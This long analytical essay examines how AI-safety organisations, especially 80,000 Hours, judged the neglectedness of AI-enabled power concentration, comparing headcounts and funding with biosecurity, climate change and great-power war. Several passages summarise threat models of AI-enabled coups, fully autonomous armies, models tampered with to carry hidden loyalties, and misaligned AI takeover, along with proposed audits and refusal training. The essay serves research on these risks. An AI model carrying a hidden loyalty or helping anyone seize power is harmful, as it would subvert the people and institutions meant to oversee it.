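The paper describes the use of fully autonomous forces as a wholly new route to power, because nobody has previously been able to command a large army without soldiers. Its explanation of why coups succeed comes from existing research, as do some of its remedies, such as making sure that no single person commands enough force to stage one. Other remedies require technical work on AI: auditing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and protecting them from tampering by a company's own senior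 executives. This technical work is the strongest reason to treat the problem as a separate field.

All of this depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategy, and the military routes also need machines that can fully replace soldiers. The April 2025 paper said that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. It also conceded that obvious misalignment, meaning AI that visibly fails to do what its operators want, would make a coup less likely, because a plotter would hesitate to rely on such AI.

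### What 80,000 Hours counted

80,000 Hours published *AI-enabled power grabs*, a short exploratory profile, in the same month as the Forethought report. The profile covered AI developers seizing control, military coups, and political leaders using AI to entrench themselves. 80,000 Hours called for much more work on all three but gave no figures for the people or money already involved. In June 2025 it moved the problem near the top of its list and called it neglected, still without having published any figures.

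Hadshar's longer replacement, which 80,000 Hours last updated in December 2025, gives one. She acknowledges that many people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work on power concentration in general, but she counts only those who focus on the AI-driven kind. She knew of a few dozen such people at a handful of organisations, and fewer still who worked on it full time.

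This is a narrow count, and people in AI safety have counted the other two fields in much the same way. The 80,000 Hours problem list puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1 billion to $2 billion a year. Its pandemics profile cites around $130 billion for disease outbreaks of all kinds, so the list must be using a much narrower count. Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, also excludes most health spending in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* and arrives at probably less than $10 billion for worst-case pandemics. Chaver's survey of AI infrastructure security found 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, alongside an industry with sales in the hundreds of billions. Hadshar's profile is where we would expect 80,000 Hours to treat the size of political science as a reason to consider work on power concentration less neglected, but she does the opposite.

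This treatment may even slightly overstate how neglected the political problem is relative to biosecurity. Lewis's estimate of $1 billion for biosecurity gave general programmes some credit for helping against the worst pandemics. Hadshar's count gives no credit to courts, election monitors or military lawyers, although some of their work would presumably help against an AI-enabled coup.

That omission became harder to defend as the subject grew. In her profile, Hadshar worries about power grabs, but also that automation could make a company rich enough to ignore governments, and that people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. In her illustrative scenario, no one needs to stage a coup. AI companies come to provide most of the US government's tax revenue, and their systems filter the information that reaches officials and the public. She told 80,000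 Hours in an interview that she mostly pictured soft power of this kind, such as turning public opinion against rivals and striking deals, with elections continuing but no longer deciding much.

Hadshar widened the problem to include corporate wealth buying political influence, but her count of people working on it still excludes antitrust lawyers and people who work on lobbying and press freedom. Excluding them is reasonable for research on robot armies, but less so for this broader problem. Her reason is that existing work addresses moderate concentrations of power, while she is concerned with extreme ones. She may well be right, but she doesn't estimate how much the existing work would help.

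The count could also miss people who do relevant work under another name. Hadshar recommends auditing models and securing AI companies against insiders, and Chaver estimated that 30 to 50 people were already working on protecting models from tampering. That group is about as large as Hadshar's few dozen, and it is unclear how far the two overlap. In a note, Hadshar lists six organisations that have researched the problem or are interested in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. Adding up their staff would not give a better figure, because the list includes organisations that may only be interested.

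### The $4 million grant round

As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants for AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though she said more money was available privately. The funder was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, because its programme matches the one she described in size and subject. According to FLI's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the programme offered up to $4 million, and FLI reviewed applications in two rounds, from July and October 2024, and made 13 awards.

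Neither Hadshar's profile nor FLI's description gives an annual figure. If FLI gave away the full amount, the average award would be roughly $308,000, and if every project also ran for the three-year maximum, spending would be about $1.3 million a year. In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving alone expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026.

FLI applied a narrow definition when it chose what to fund, discouraging projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms" and projects that did not focus on AI. Even so, few of the projects it describes are about anyone seizing control of a state. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, which is ordinary watchdog journalism on a new subject. The software non-profit OpenMined is building a way for publishers to keep control of their data and charge AI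 companies for each query. The Center for AI Safety received money to organise research on safeguards that people can't easily remove from openly available models, which is at least as relevant to bioweapons as to dictatorship.

Other grants are closer to Hadshar's main concern. Formation Research will try to forecast how power structures could become permanent, and another team will develop an index of how AI contributes to authoritarian rule. But anyone who discounts pandemic spending because it isn't aimed at the worst case should also discount FLI's $4 million, which might leave less than half. The field then looks more neglected than it does from the headline figure. Counting private money would make it look less neglected, but the amount is unknown.

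### Why the ranking rose

The problem became more prominent at 80,000 Hours while the number of people known to work on it was going up.

| Date | Problem | People known to work on it | Position at 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Stable totalitarianism | Nobody full time | Sometimes recommended |
| June 2024 | Stable totalitarianism | Nobody whose work focused entirely on it | Sometimes recommended |
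| June 2025 | AI-enabled power grabs | No figure given | Near the top of the list |
| December 2025 | Extreme power concentration | A few dozen, fewer full time | Highest priority |

By July 2026, 80,000 Hours listed extreme power concentration second among its core problems, after power-seeking AI systems and ahead of engineered pandemics. A political problem that a large academic discipline already studies had overtaken biosecurity, the field that AI safety supposedly favoured.

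The problem rose in the ranking even though it had become less neglected. If we treat the earlier zero as one person and the later few dozen as 36, the next person's work becomes 36 times less valuable under the ITN formula, all else being equal, which is a fall of about three points on the 80,000 Hours scale. Either the organisation judged that the problem's importance or tractability had risen by more than that, or the ranking did not follow the formula.

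The rise from nobody to dozens partly reflects different definitions of the problem. FLI was already inviting applications on AI-driven power concentration by July 2024, within weeks of Clare writing that he knew of nobody focused on stable totalitarianism. Some of the people Hadshar later counted were probably already working by then, but on a problem with a different name. Correcting for this would reduce the growth but not reverse it.

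The reasons 80,000 Hours gave for the new entry in June 2025 were mostly about importance. It had long ranked AI first, but had mainly meant AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. It wrote that more issues had come into view as the technology advanced. It thought artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2030, which made any problems that might result more urgent. It also wanted the new entry to focus on the scenarios it considered most likely to be severe and urgent, and to cover control that falls short of totalitarianism.

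Before that last change, Clare's estimate of 0.3 per cent covered only regimes that would rule indefinitely. The problem now includes any small group that makes all the important decisions, whether or not it oppresses anyone or lasts for ever. This broader set of outcomes is bound to be more probable, which removes the main reason for the old, low ranking. The change doesn't prove that the problem is more important, because the outcomes are also less bad on average.

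Hadshar's case for the problem's importance relies on a comparison with AI takeover, which 80,000 Hours ranks first. If a misaligned AI could use superhuman planning, hacking and persuasion to seize power, a person in command of an obedient AI could use the same abilities, so anyone who takes the first danger seriously has reason to worry about the second. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because a human takeover requires a person who wants to seize power and can keep rivals from getting similar AI. Hadshar grants that power might stay distributed, since AI progress might not give any developer a lasting lead, and voters, the media and most powerful people would have strong reasons to resist.

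She gives no numerical estimate of her own, but calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely" and considers the overall probability high enough to be very concerning. She cites forecasts for parts of the argument, such as a 30 per cent chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. In a survey she uses, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the full automation of jobs at 2116. Clare's multiplication was rough, but readers could see which step they disagreed with. The new profile doesn't make clear whether 80,000 Hours has decided that Clare was too optimistic or whether the wider definition accounts for the whole difference.

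Neglectedness did play some part. In June 2025 80,000 Hours wrote that because so few people worked on power grabs, it might be even more important for people to consider working on them than on AI takeover. The figures in its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* are consistent with this: probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and numbers "in the tens" on many other AI risks. With 36 people working on power concentration, an extra person there would do about 28 times as much good as one added to the 1,000, if the two problems were equally important and tractable. The small size of the field can explain why power concentration competes with AI takeover for first place, but not why it ranks so far above stable totalitarianism, which nobody was working on.

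80,000 Hours also said that the new ranking might not last, because more research might show the problem to be less pressing, or solving the other problems on the list might also solve most of this one. For example, audits for hidden goals help against both AIs that scheme and executives who try to use AI to seize power.

The high ranking and the Forethought report are not independent judgments of how serious the danger is. Hadshar, who wrote the profile, works at Forethought. 80,000 Hours names Forethought among the organisations whose advice it uses, and Will MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and established Forethought.

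### Highest priority, few recruits

Despite the ranking, 80,000 Hours advises most readers to bear the problem in mind rather than work on it directly. It knows of no interventions that it would confidently direct many people towards, there are few jobs, and badly executed plans could backfire. It thinks working on the problem is pretty likely to be the best option for people who are well placed to help. People at AI companies can also help without changing jobs, by noticing when a policy or product would give someone too much power.

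This makes the head count harder to interpret. On the usual reasoning, a field with a few dozen people has plenty of good work left for newcomers. But if the field can absorb only a few more people at a time, its small size doesn't help the thousandth applicant. The count is also partly a result of 80,000 Hours' advice, because if readers follow it, few will enter the field and it will go on looking neglected. The low number therefore doesn't prove that AI safety dismissed the problem. 80,000 Hours, one of the main organisations that direct people into AI safety, ranks the problem second and still tells most of them not to enter the field.

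### New money in 2026

The largest addition to publicly announced funding since Hadshar's count is probably a call from Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risks. Typical grants under its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, 2026, start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year and last 6 to 18 months. Two grants at the top of that range would match the whole FLI round. If Longview made twenty grants averaging $500,000 a year, the total of $10 million a year would fund 100 workers at the 80,000 Hours conversion rate. That is more than twice the few dozen Hadshar knew of, so her count could quickly become out of date.

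Longview still thinks too few people work directly on the problem. It calls the field "nascent" and offers separate career funding to bring in more people. The money can pay for post-docs, training, or time off from teaching, so Longview evidently hopes to recruit academics. Its twelve priority areas include secret loyalties, AI that follows the law, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the economics of a world with little human work. Longview says most of these areas already have active research communities, and it wants to push them to take continued AI progress seriously.

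Longview is thus treating the established fields as a source of people and ideas, much as Lewis wanted to steer biosecurity towards the worst risks. It asks applicants to focus tightly on extreme power concentration caused by AI, but accepts defences that aren't specific to AI, reasoning that many checks and balances apply generally. If general defences can qualify for these grants, some of the existing work on them should count when measuring how neglected the problem is.

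How much other funders add depends on which work is counted. Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* (2025) records a one-year grant of $367,500 to the AI Now Institute for research on unaccountable and concentrated power in the tech industry. The grant is larger than the average FLI award and close in subject to several FLI projects, but Hadshar's figure covers only a dedicated public programme and so excludes it. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a much larger set of awards for work on AI and the public good, including $500,000 each for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Most of that money supports present-day civil liberties, labour and accountability. Counting all of these awards would raise the total to more than five times FLI's $4 million, though only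 a fraction of the money seems likely to help against an AI-enabled coup.

Coefficient Giving's spending on power concentration is the hardest to estimate. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50 per cent, but this total covers every cause from global health to AI. If 1 per cent went to power concentration, that would be about $10 million, two and a half times the only public funding round that Hadshar could find.

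80,000 Hours says on its problem list that it would have to move these issues down if working on them were common sense. If it follows that rule, more attention should eventually lower the ranking of power grabs. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours still described power grabs on the list as a completely new field with "only a handful of people", fewer than the few dozen it gave in its profile three months earlier. Both figures predate Longview's grants.

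## The argument that political science already covers the problem

No funder or leading AI safety researcher appears to have argued in public that the field should leave power concentration alone because political scientists already study it. 80,000 Hours came closest when it remarked that political scientists and others put a great deal of effort into safeguarding liberal democracy. David Althaus also called totalitarianism arguably more crowded than AI, but he wanted people to take totalitarianism more seriously.

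AI safety may have given power concentration too little attention, but nobody can show that it misused neglectedness unless somebody gave neglectedness as the reason. People could have made that argument privately, since many decisions about careers and grants begin in private conversations, but what funders published from 2015 onwards is mostly evidence against this.

### Open Philanthropy's early reasoning

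Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief investigation from 2015, groups government surveillance, cyberattacks and AI-run military strategy as ways to use AI as a weapon or for social control. Open Philanthropy thought these dangers might be as important as losing control of AI, and noted that they had received less analysis. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic but was then a Baidu researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that AI able to manage a country's military strategy might be one of the most understudied and serious risks, though also among the hardest to address.

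People have studied military strategy for centuries, so Amodei must have been thinking only of work on what AI would change. Open Philanthropy also did not distinguish between cyberattacks and social control. It considered both under-analysed, although computer security was already a large industry.

The next year Holden Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, explained why Open Philanthropy, which he led, would make AI a major priority. He grouped authoritarians with terrorists as people who might misuse a very powerful technology, and thought the damage could be permanent. He wanted institutions with policy expertise to work out how governments and companies should respond. His biggest reservation about AI risk had long been tractability, since work on a technology that might be decades away could easily be futile. He also worried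 that people paid to discuss misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might cause premature regulation.

Karnofsky did count crowding against a different problem, the unemployment and inequality caused by automation. He was less inclined to work on these issues partly because he considered them "somewhat less neglected" than misuse and accidents. He also expected them to develop gradually and do less extreme damage, but said his view could easily change.

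This is the best evidence for the complaint among Open Philanthropy's early statements, because Hadshar's account of power concentration now includes companies that automation makes rich enough to ignore governments. Karnofsky may also have counted unevenly. He called AI risk highly neglected, despite the size of AI research, because few researchers worked on reducing the risks. But he didn't say how many economists were studying the effects of AI as powerful as he envisioned. Still, he classed the deliberate use of AI to gain power as misuse, and didn't call work on misuse crowded.

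Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, came close to making the opposite argument in a 2017 talk. He distinguished technical alignment from "strategic risks", which included the possibility that a government or company with a strong lead in AI would use it against most people's interests. He said academic machine learning already had people with the right skills for alignment work, so grants could have a direct effect there. But he knew of no academic field that was a natural fit for work on strategic risks. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure where to find the people this work needed, who would have to understand geopolitics, global governance, the history of technology and AI itself.

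By then Open Philanthropy had made large grants to AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, while Dewey described its activities on strategic risks as "pretty scattered and experimental". His explanation was that there was too little of a field to fund, although the grants alone might suggest that the funder thought politics was for others to work on. When an audience member suggested that strategic risks might be the biggest of all, he answered that they needed experts working on them full time.

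### Karnofsky's later views

Karnofsky came closer to the complaint in early 2023. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on his blog Cold Takes, he wrote that concern about power imbalances was "generally overrated compared to misaligned AI", though still very important. This argument concerns how much attention the problem gets, and it does count against a political problem.

However, the attention Karnofsky had in mind came from people who wanted a particular country or company to win the race to powerful AI. He thought people get more excited about helping the good guys win than about preventing a disaster that would hurt everyone, and that they are too confident about who the good guys are. Such enthusiasm is very different from scholarship on how to keep power divided, and it might even help concentrate it. He also said he hadn't seen much exploration of whether rival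 countries could agree in advance to share resources and territory instead of competing for everything, a question that specialists in international relations might have been expected to cover.

He also put misalignment first for a reason that doesn't depend on attention. If misaligned AI defeats humanity, it no longer matters which humans would have held power.

By July 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, and his emphasis had changed. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said his community had been "just a little over focused" on misalignment and that power grabs needed more attention. He guessed that a human takeover was less likely than an AI takeover but would probably be worse, because people are more likely than AIs to be vindictive. He was trying to help Anthropic work out how to prevent a human takeover. He agreed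 with the critics that the field had got the balance somewhat wrong, but he described an imbalance between two dangers from AI and did not blame it on deference to political scientists.

### A forum comment from 2024

The closest argument to this one appears in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. A 2024 post about work on catastrophic risks suggested that people concerned with AI might focus somewhat too much on misalignment compared with misuse or concentration of power. A commenter asked why concentration of power should be a priority when many powerful actors were already determined to spread the technology as fast as possible.

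The commenter counted three kinds of existing effort: large laboratories that release their models openly, government money for commercialising AI, and researchers who publish how to build such systems. The commenter added that the government money far exceeded spending on AI safety. None of this is political science, and it counts as work on the problem only if the remedy for concentrated power is to give more people powerful AI.

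That remedy would help in some cases, because a group that wants to seize power usually needs something its opponents lack, and an openly available model gives both sides the same tools. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky saw a weakness where the plotter is a head of state, who has an army as well as the model. He thought this might still be all right because other heads of state would have the model too. But that protects other countries better than it protects the leader's own citizens. Open models also do little about a hidden loyalty in the particular system an army has bought.

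Some of the spending could make matters worse, because government money for commercialising AI may go to the companies that are already ahead and widen their lead. This way of counting also looks odd in biology, where a laboratory that publishes a method for making a dangerous virus is spreading technology, but nobody would count its budget as biosecurity spending.

The commenter mainly objected that most measures against concentrated power would spread dangerous technology that nobody could defend against, and asked for proposals without this drawback. Karnofsky later described several to 80,000 Hours. An AI company could keep a full record of how it trains each model. It could require anyone who wants to change a model, including the chief executive, to explain the purpose and show the training data to someone else. It could also publish rules for the model's behavior that only the board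 could revoke, and only in public.

He also suggested training AI to refuse to help with a power grab. Training it to report suspected plots would be riskier, because it would sometimes accuse innocent users. Karnofsky said he had no plan that would bring the risk below 1 per cent. None of these measures gives more people access to a powerful model, so the objection is much weaker against them than against proposals to release the most capable models openly.

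Another commenter in the same discussion couldn't see how people could control a superintelligent AI, and so doubted that anyone could use one to seize power. Someone replied that a very advanced chatbot might give excellent advice on how to become world leader without ever acting on its own. They were disagreeing about whether the danger is real, which doesn't depend on how many people study politics.

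### Three different claims

"Political science already covers it" can mean that scholars study the problem, that other people fund action against it, or that a newcomer would add little. People easily confuse these claims, but only the third is about marginal value. The first two are evidence for the third, though sometimes weak evidence.

AI safety has taken up biology and computer security even though universities have departments for both, so scholarly attention alone has not been enough to keep it out of a field. A rule against entering fields that scholars already study would even have ruled out AI safety itself. In 2016 Karnofsky described AI research as a substantial and growing field with a significant academic presence and plenty of corporate money, but still called the effort to reduce its risks highly neglected.

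A rule against entering fields that others already fund would have been a stronger reason to stay out of biosecurity and information security than out of politics. Customers spend more than $200 billion a year on information security, and governments spend billions on biosecurity, while Clare put the budgets of think tanks that defend democratic institutions at no more than $100 million. Politics looks comparably well funded only if part of military spending is counted.

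How much a newcomer would add depends on the job, as Lewis argued about biosecurity. An auditor who looks for hidden loyalties in AI models may be harder to replace than another scholar of elections.

Karnofsky used an argument of this kind in 2025, but against work on cyberattacks. He told 80,000 Hours that people already have defences they don't bother to use, such as taking systems offline or requiring more authentication, and would start using them if attacks got worse. Worms, which copy themselves between computers, became much less damaging once automatic software updates were common. He also expected friendly hackers to use AI to find and fix flaws. His other main reason was that cyberattacks had done little catastrophic harm so far. Attacks on infrastructure had usually caused shutdowns of a few hours, and he found the results of Russia's attacks on Ukraine underwhelming.

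He said that most of these points did not apply to bioweapons. So one of the most influential people in AI safety gave a technical problem low priority partly because he expected others to deal with it, and asked for more work on a political problem in the same interview. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were right. AI-enabled attacks have become more serious since he spoke, but Google and Microsoft have responded much as he expected.

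Someone could make the same argument about power grabs. 80,000 Hours points out that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme power concentration, including most powerful people, who might lose to rivals. But a company can repair its software after the first attack, whereas a successful coup may remove the people who would have responded. Defenders of democracy have to be ready beforehand, so it matters a lot whether they are already thinking about AI.

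### What coup research covers

The study of coups is a good test because it is an established part of political science, and Tom Davidson relied on it to identify where the danger was likely to be when he wrote about AI-enabled coups. He told AXRP that mature democracies have lately looked much less robust against leaders who remove the checks on their own power than against military coups, and gave Hungary as his best recent example. He therefore paid close attention to how AI might help a leader already in office.

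Davidson also relied on Naunihal Singh's account of how plotters bluff an army into submission. In one tactic Singh describes, they gather the senior officers, announce that all of them have agreed to a coup, and wait. Some officers may have agreed and others may have given vague answers, so nobody can be sure who is on which side. If no one objects, the announcement becomes believable.

Davidson had to add the effect of replacing those officers, and everyone below them, with machines. Singh's theory is about what people believe about one another. Copies of a single AI model could all have the same loyalty from the start, so a plotter who had tampered with the model would not need to bluff them. Research on human armies can't explain how an inspector could find the tampering or whom a legislature should allow to give the model orders.

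Existing scholarship therefore answered much of the question but not the part about AI. Coup scholars could have filled that gap, and some may be doing so. But when Hadshar announced her 80,000 Hours profile in *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, she thought it was one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. She is better placed to know what people in AI safety have written than what political scientists have. For instance, she might never come across work on digital surveillance by a scholar of authoritarian rule.

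Similarly, virologists knew how to grow viruses long before anyone tested whether a chatbot could help a novice do it. Their knowledge made the test possible, but the test was still needed. The argument that coup research leaves nothing for AI safety to do would apply equally to virology.

### Richard Ngo's criticism

AI safety may have lacked political thinking even if nobody decided to leave it to political scientists. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this criticism in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston in late 2024. He said that the movement had first developed ideas, then built organisations, and was now influencing national politics, where mistakes could do great harm. He argued that it needed people who thought about the large forces that shape countries over decades, and that it had been bad at this. He blamed environmentalists for holding back nuclear power, and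 warned that AI safety could make a comparable mistake by centralising control over AI, which would make a takeover easier.

Ngo also suggested that bioweapons had attracted so much attention because people in AI governance tended to fear mainly that AI would let anyone do enormous damage, and bioweapons are an obvious example of that danger. He thought people with this fear favoured central control, whereas those who mainly feared that AI would put too much power in a few hands favoured decentralisation.

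If Ngo is right, political temperament could explain much of the difference in treatment, even if nobody had thought about neglectedness. That would be a kind of bias, though not the one in the complaint. His guess is plausible, but he offered it tentatively and based it mostly on his impressions of people he had met. We would expect a lack of political thinking whether people had chosen to leave politics to the experts or had never considered the question.

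Readers disputed much of the talk when Ngo posted a transcript in 2025. One replied that the American left already worries about concentrated power, citing its campaigns against large technology companies and for stronger antitrust enforcement. Ngo agreed about corporate power, but thought people inside government would find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. Another reader objected to his description of the left as favouring control and the right decentralisation, saying that many people on the left want power spread more widely.

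The most telling criticism was about a number. Ngo had said that the American economy grew twice as fast as Europe's over 20 years, basically because of regulation. A reader pointed out that from 2000 to 2022 the economy grew by about 55 per cent in the United States and 35 per cent in the European Union, but the population grew by about 20 per cent and 5 per cent. If the American population had grown only as fast as Europe's, with the same output per person, the size of the economy relative to 2000 would have been

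1.55 × 1.05 / 1.20 ≈ 1.36

That is growth of 36 per cent, almost the same as Europe's.

An economist would probably have noticed this error before giving the talk. Such errors are the best argument for leaving politics to people with the right training, because a confident amateur can do harm. But AI researchers can make equally bad mistakes about viruses or computer networks. When Open Philanthropy took up biosecurity and information security, it looked for specialists to hire, and a funder worried about amateurs in politics could do the same.

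## Climate change and great-power war as comparison cases

Climate change and war between great powers both occupy far more people than AI safety does. Scientists, engineers and economists do much of the work on climate, while diplomats, soldiers and political scientists work on war. The 80,000 Hours list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January 2026 ranked extreme power concentration second, great-power conflict fifth and climate change ninth and last. If 80,000 Hours penalised political fields for being crowded but not technical ones, climate change should rank well and war badly, which is the reverse of their order on the list.

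### How 80,000 Hours counts climate spending

80,000 Hours at first defined the climate problem narrowly. Its *New report* (2016) introduced a profile of extreme climate change, and based the case for working on it on a small chance that emissions would cause very large temperature rises. The forum post *Updated climate change problem profile* quotes an early version that estimated worldwide spending at $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year. 80,000 Hours reduced this estimate to an effective $10 billion to $100 billion on the grounds that much of the spending would have happened for other reasons, did not focus on extreme risks, or was poorly allocated.

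This is the same kind of quality adjustment that Lewis made for biosecurity. Even with it, climate change scored only 2 out of 12 for neglectedness. A factor of ten is worth two points on that scale, so the score would have been about zero without the adjustment.

The discount later disappeared. The current profile, 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, puts spending at over $640 billion a year and calls the problem far less neglected than others the organisation prioritises. EA Forum's *Climate change* page names Benjamin Hilton as the profile's author and dates it to May 2022. In September 2022 Hilton also published the short profile of stable totalitarianism that preceded Clare's 2024 one, and in it he said he knew of nobody working on the problem full time. Within four months, Hilton used a very broad count for a mainly technical problem and the narrowest possible count for a political one,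 an inconsistency that favours the political problem.

Comparisons between climate change and pandemics have varied even more. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) compared all climate finance with all biosecurity funding. In its problem list and career guide, 80,000 Hours has since compared climate spending with funding aimed at only the worst pandemics.

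| Where 80,000 Hours made the comparison | Climate change, per year | Pandemics, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate profile, 2022 | $640 billion | $1 billion (catastrophic pandemics) | 640 |
| Ranking update, October 2024 | $1.265 trillion | No figure given (all biosecurity) | about 10 |
| Problem list, March 2026 | No figure given | $1–2 billion (engineered pandemics) | 500 |
| Career guide, text | $1.6 trillion | Under $10 billion (worst-case pandemics) | over 160 |
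| Career guide, chart | $100 billion | $10 billion (catastrophic pandemics) | 10 |

Depending on the comparison, the gap ranges from two points on the neglectedness scale to more than five, and a gap of more than five is enough for a confident ranking. The October 2024 comparison is the fairest because both sides are broad. The career guide's chart shows climate change receiving a sixteenth of the amount given in the text, so 80,000 Hours may still be discounting the total in some way. The gap is also small for philanthropy alone, which 80,000 Hours puts at $6 billion to $10 billion a year for climate change and $1 billion for pandemic prevention.

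80,000 Hours therefore used a broad count for climate change, which it ranks low, and a narrow count for a problem it ranks high. This is roughly how, according to the complaint, people in AI safety treated political power.

### Why climate change fell in the ranking

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its most pressing problems and placed it beside global health. Its first reason was crowding. It argued that the 100,000th person to work on an issue will probably have less impact than the 100th. If returns are logarithmic, the 100,000th person has a thousandth of the 100th person's impact. 80,000 Hours didn't say how many places climate change had dropped because of crowding.

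Crowding better explains why climate change ranked below AI and pandemics than why it fell in 2024. Spending had roughly doubled since the previous estimate, but that is worth only 0.6 points, and the field had been crowded all along. The other reasons probably mattered more to the timing. Projected warming by 2100 under governments' policies fell from about 3.9°C in 2014 to about 2.7°C in 2024. 80,000 Hours put the risk of climate change directly causing human extinction at less than 1 in a million. It conceded that climate change might be more tractable than some of its top problems, because emissions are easy to measure and several countries have already cut them, but thought this didn't make up for the crowding and the smaller scale.

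In the same announcement, 80,000 Hours created its category of emerging challenges, which included stable totalitarianism, and described most of them as "incredibly neglected". It thus counted crowding against a technical field and neglect in favour of a political problem.

Some people in effective altruism object that the test should be how far spending falls short of what the problem requires. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has called for three to six times the current funding. 80,000 Hours has itself suggested a similar test, which is to look for the problems furthest from their ideal share of the world's resources. But a field with a few dozen people in it would need to grow much more than sixfold, unless a few hundred people would be enough.

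Counting only work on extreme warming could have made it look neglected again. 80,000 Hours says that most climate research doesn't focus on extreme scenarios or on how warming might worsen other catastrophes, and it recommends such research as a career. It gives no spending figure for this work and has not ranked climate change as a whole higher because of the gap.

Pandemic spending should be discounted more than climate spending when judging neglectedness, because less of it reduces the extreme risk. More carbon dioxide would turn two degrees of warming into six, so a subsidy for solar power reduces the extreme risk along with the ordinary one. Cheaper low-carbon technology and stronger policies have already made 5°C of warming much less likely. By contrast, an anthrax vaccine does nothing against an engineered virus.

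Restoring the old tenfold discount would not change the ranking much either. It would reduce $1.6 trillion to $160 billion, still at least 16 times the money for worst-case pandemics. 80,000 Hours also thinks climate change is less than a tenth as likely as pandemics to lead to extinction, even allowing for indirect effects such as wars. Together those differences come to a factor of 160, or more than four points, and climate change would have to be that much more tractable to make up for them. The uneven counts exaggerated the case against prioritizing climate change, but they probably didn't decide the ranking. Someone who cares mainly about deaths this century could reasonably give the extinction figures less weight.

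### Neglected work inside a crowded field

Founders Pledge funds climate work even though it concedes, in Giving Compass' *Founders Pledge Climate Change Fund*, that the problem is "not neglected". It argues that much of the money already going to climate change does less good than it could because mainstream solutions have blind spots.

Founders Pledge's *Guide to the changing landscape of climate philanthropy* reports that the topics with the most public attention get the most funding, and that most philanthropic money for clean electricity goes to renewables. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says that cars produce only about four times the emissions of cement, but electric cars get much more than four times the attention cement does. It also considers carbon removal neglected compared with green energy.

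The fund is small. Ackva, Buxton-Walsh and Sandkühler wrote that it had distributed over $10 million in its first two years, and bcause's *Founders Pledge* puts the total at almost $15 million by mid-2024. Founders Pledge reports that one grant gave Project InnerSpace $1,845,000 in January 2023 to map geothermal resources. The fund also pays for advocacy meant to influence much larger sums. Redirecting 0.01 per cent of the world's climate finance would move $160 million, more than ten times what the fund had given away. Berger used the same argument about leverage in 2014 to recommend biosecurity.

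However, even if money is badly spread, the overlooked technologies may be no better. 80,000 Hours suggests work on hot rock geothermal might do more good than work on solar or wind, but says it doesn't know because so few people have looked into it.

Some neglected work may be harmful. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2013 that American philanthropists spent a few hundred million dollars a year on limiting climate change, and the next year Berger judged most of the field more crowded than nuclear security. But he kept geoengineering research among his three leading candidates, so Open Philanthropy allowed a narrow exception within a crowded field. 80,000 Hours, however, warns that solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by deflecting sunlight, could be more dangerous than climate change, and discourages work that might advance it.

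80,000 Hours recommended the Founders Pledge fund to donors in the same announcement in which it demoted climate change. The two decisions are compatible because a donor can support an overlooked technology within a field that is ranked as a whole. Johannes Ackva, who manages the fund, also gave 80,000 Hours a reason for caution unrelated to crowding. He said that much of climate policy and technology might be settled within 10 to 15 years, before people now starting their careers are at their most productive.

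### Great-power war

The study of war is a closer parallel to the study of political power because many scholars of the two subjects belong to the same discipline. Stephen Clare wrote about great-power war for Founders Pledge in November 2021, according to EA Forum's *Great power conflict*. In mid-2022, 80,000 Hours still thought war might belong among its top priorities if someone examined it more thoroughly. It published an in-depth profile, *Great power war* (Clare, 2023), a year before Clare's 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, rates the problem "recommended" and places it among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI.

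Clare did not ignore the people already working on war. He assumed that about 250,000 US government employees deal with issues broadly related to it, and that another 10,000 people study international relations in universities and think tanks. He then guessed that 5 per cent of each group's effort goes to the issues in his profile:

250,000 × 0.05 = 12,500

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

Clare's total is 13,000 people, and he thought that counting other countries could double or triple it. The scholars and think-tank staff he included make up less than 4 per cent of the 13,000. If he had counted all 10,000 of them, the total would have risen to 22,500, which would have changed the neglectedness score by only half a point. War is crowded mainly because governments employ so many people to deal with it.

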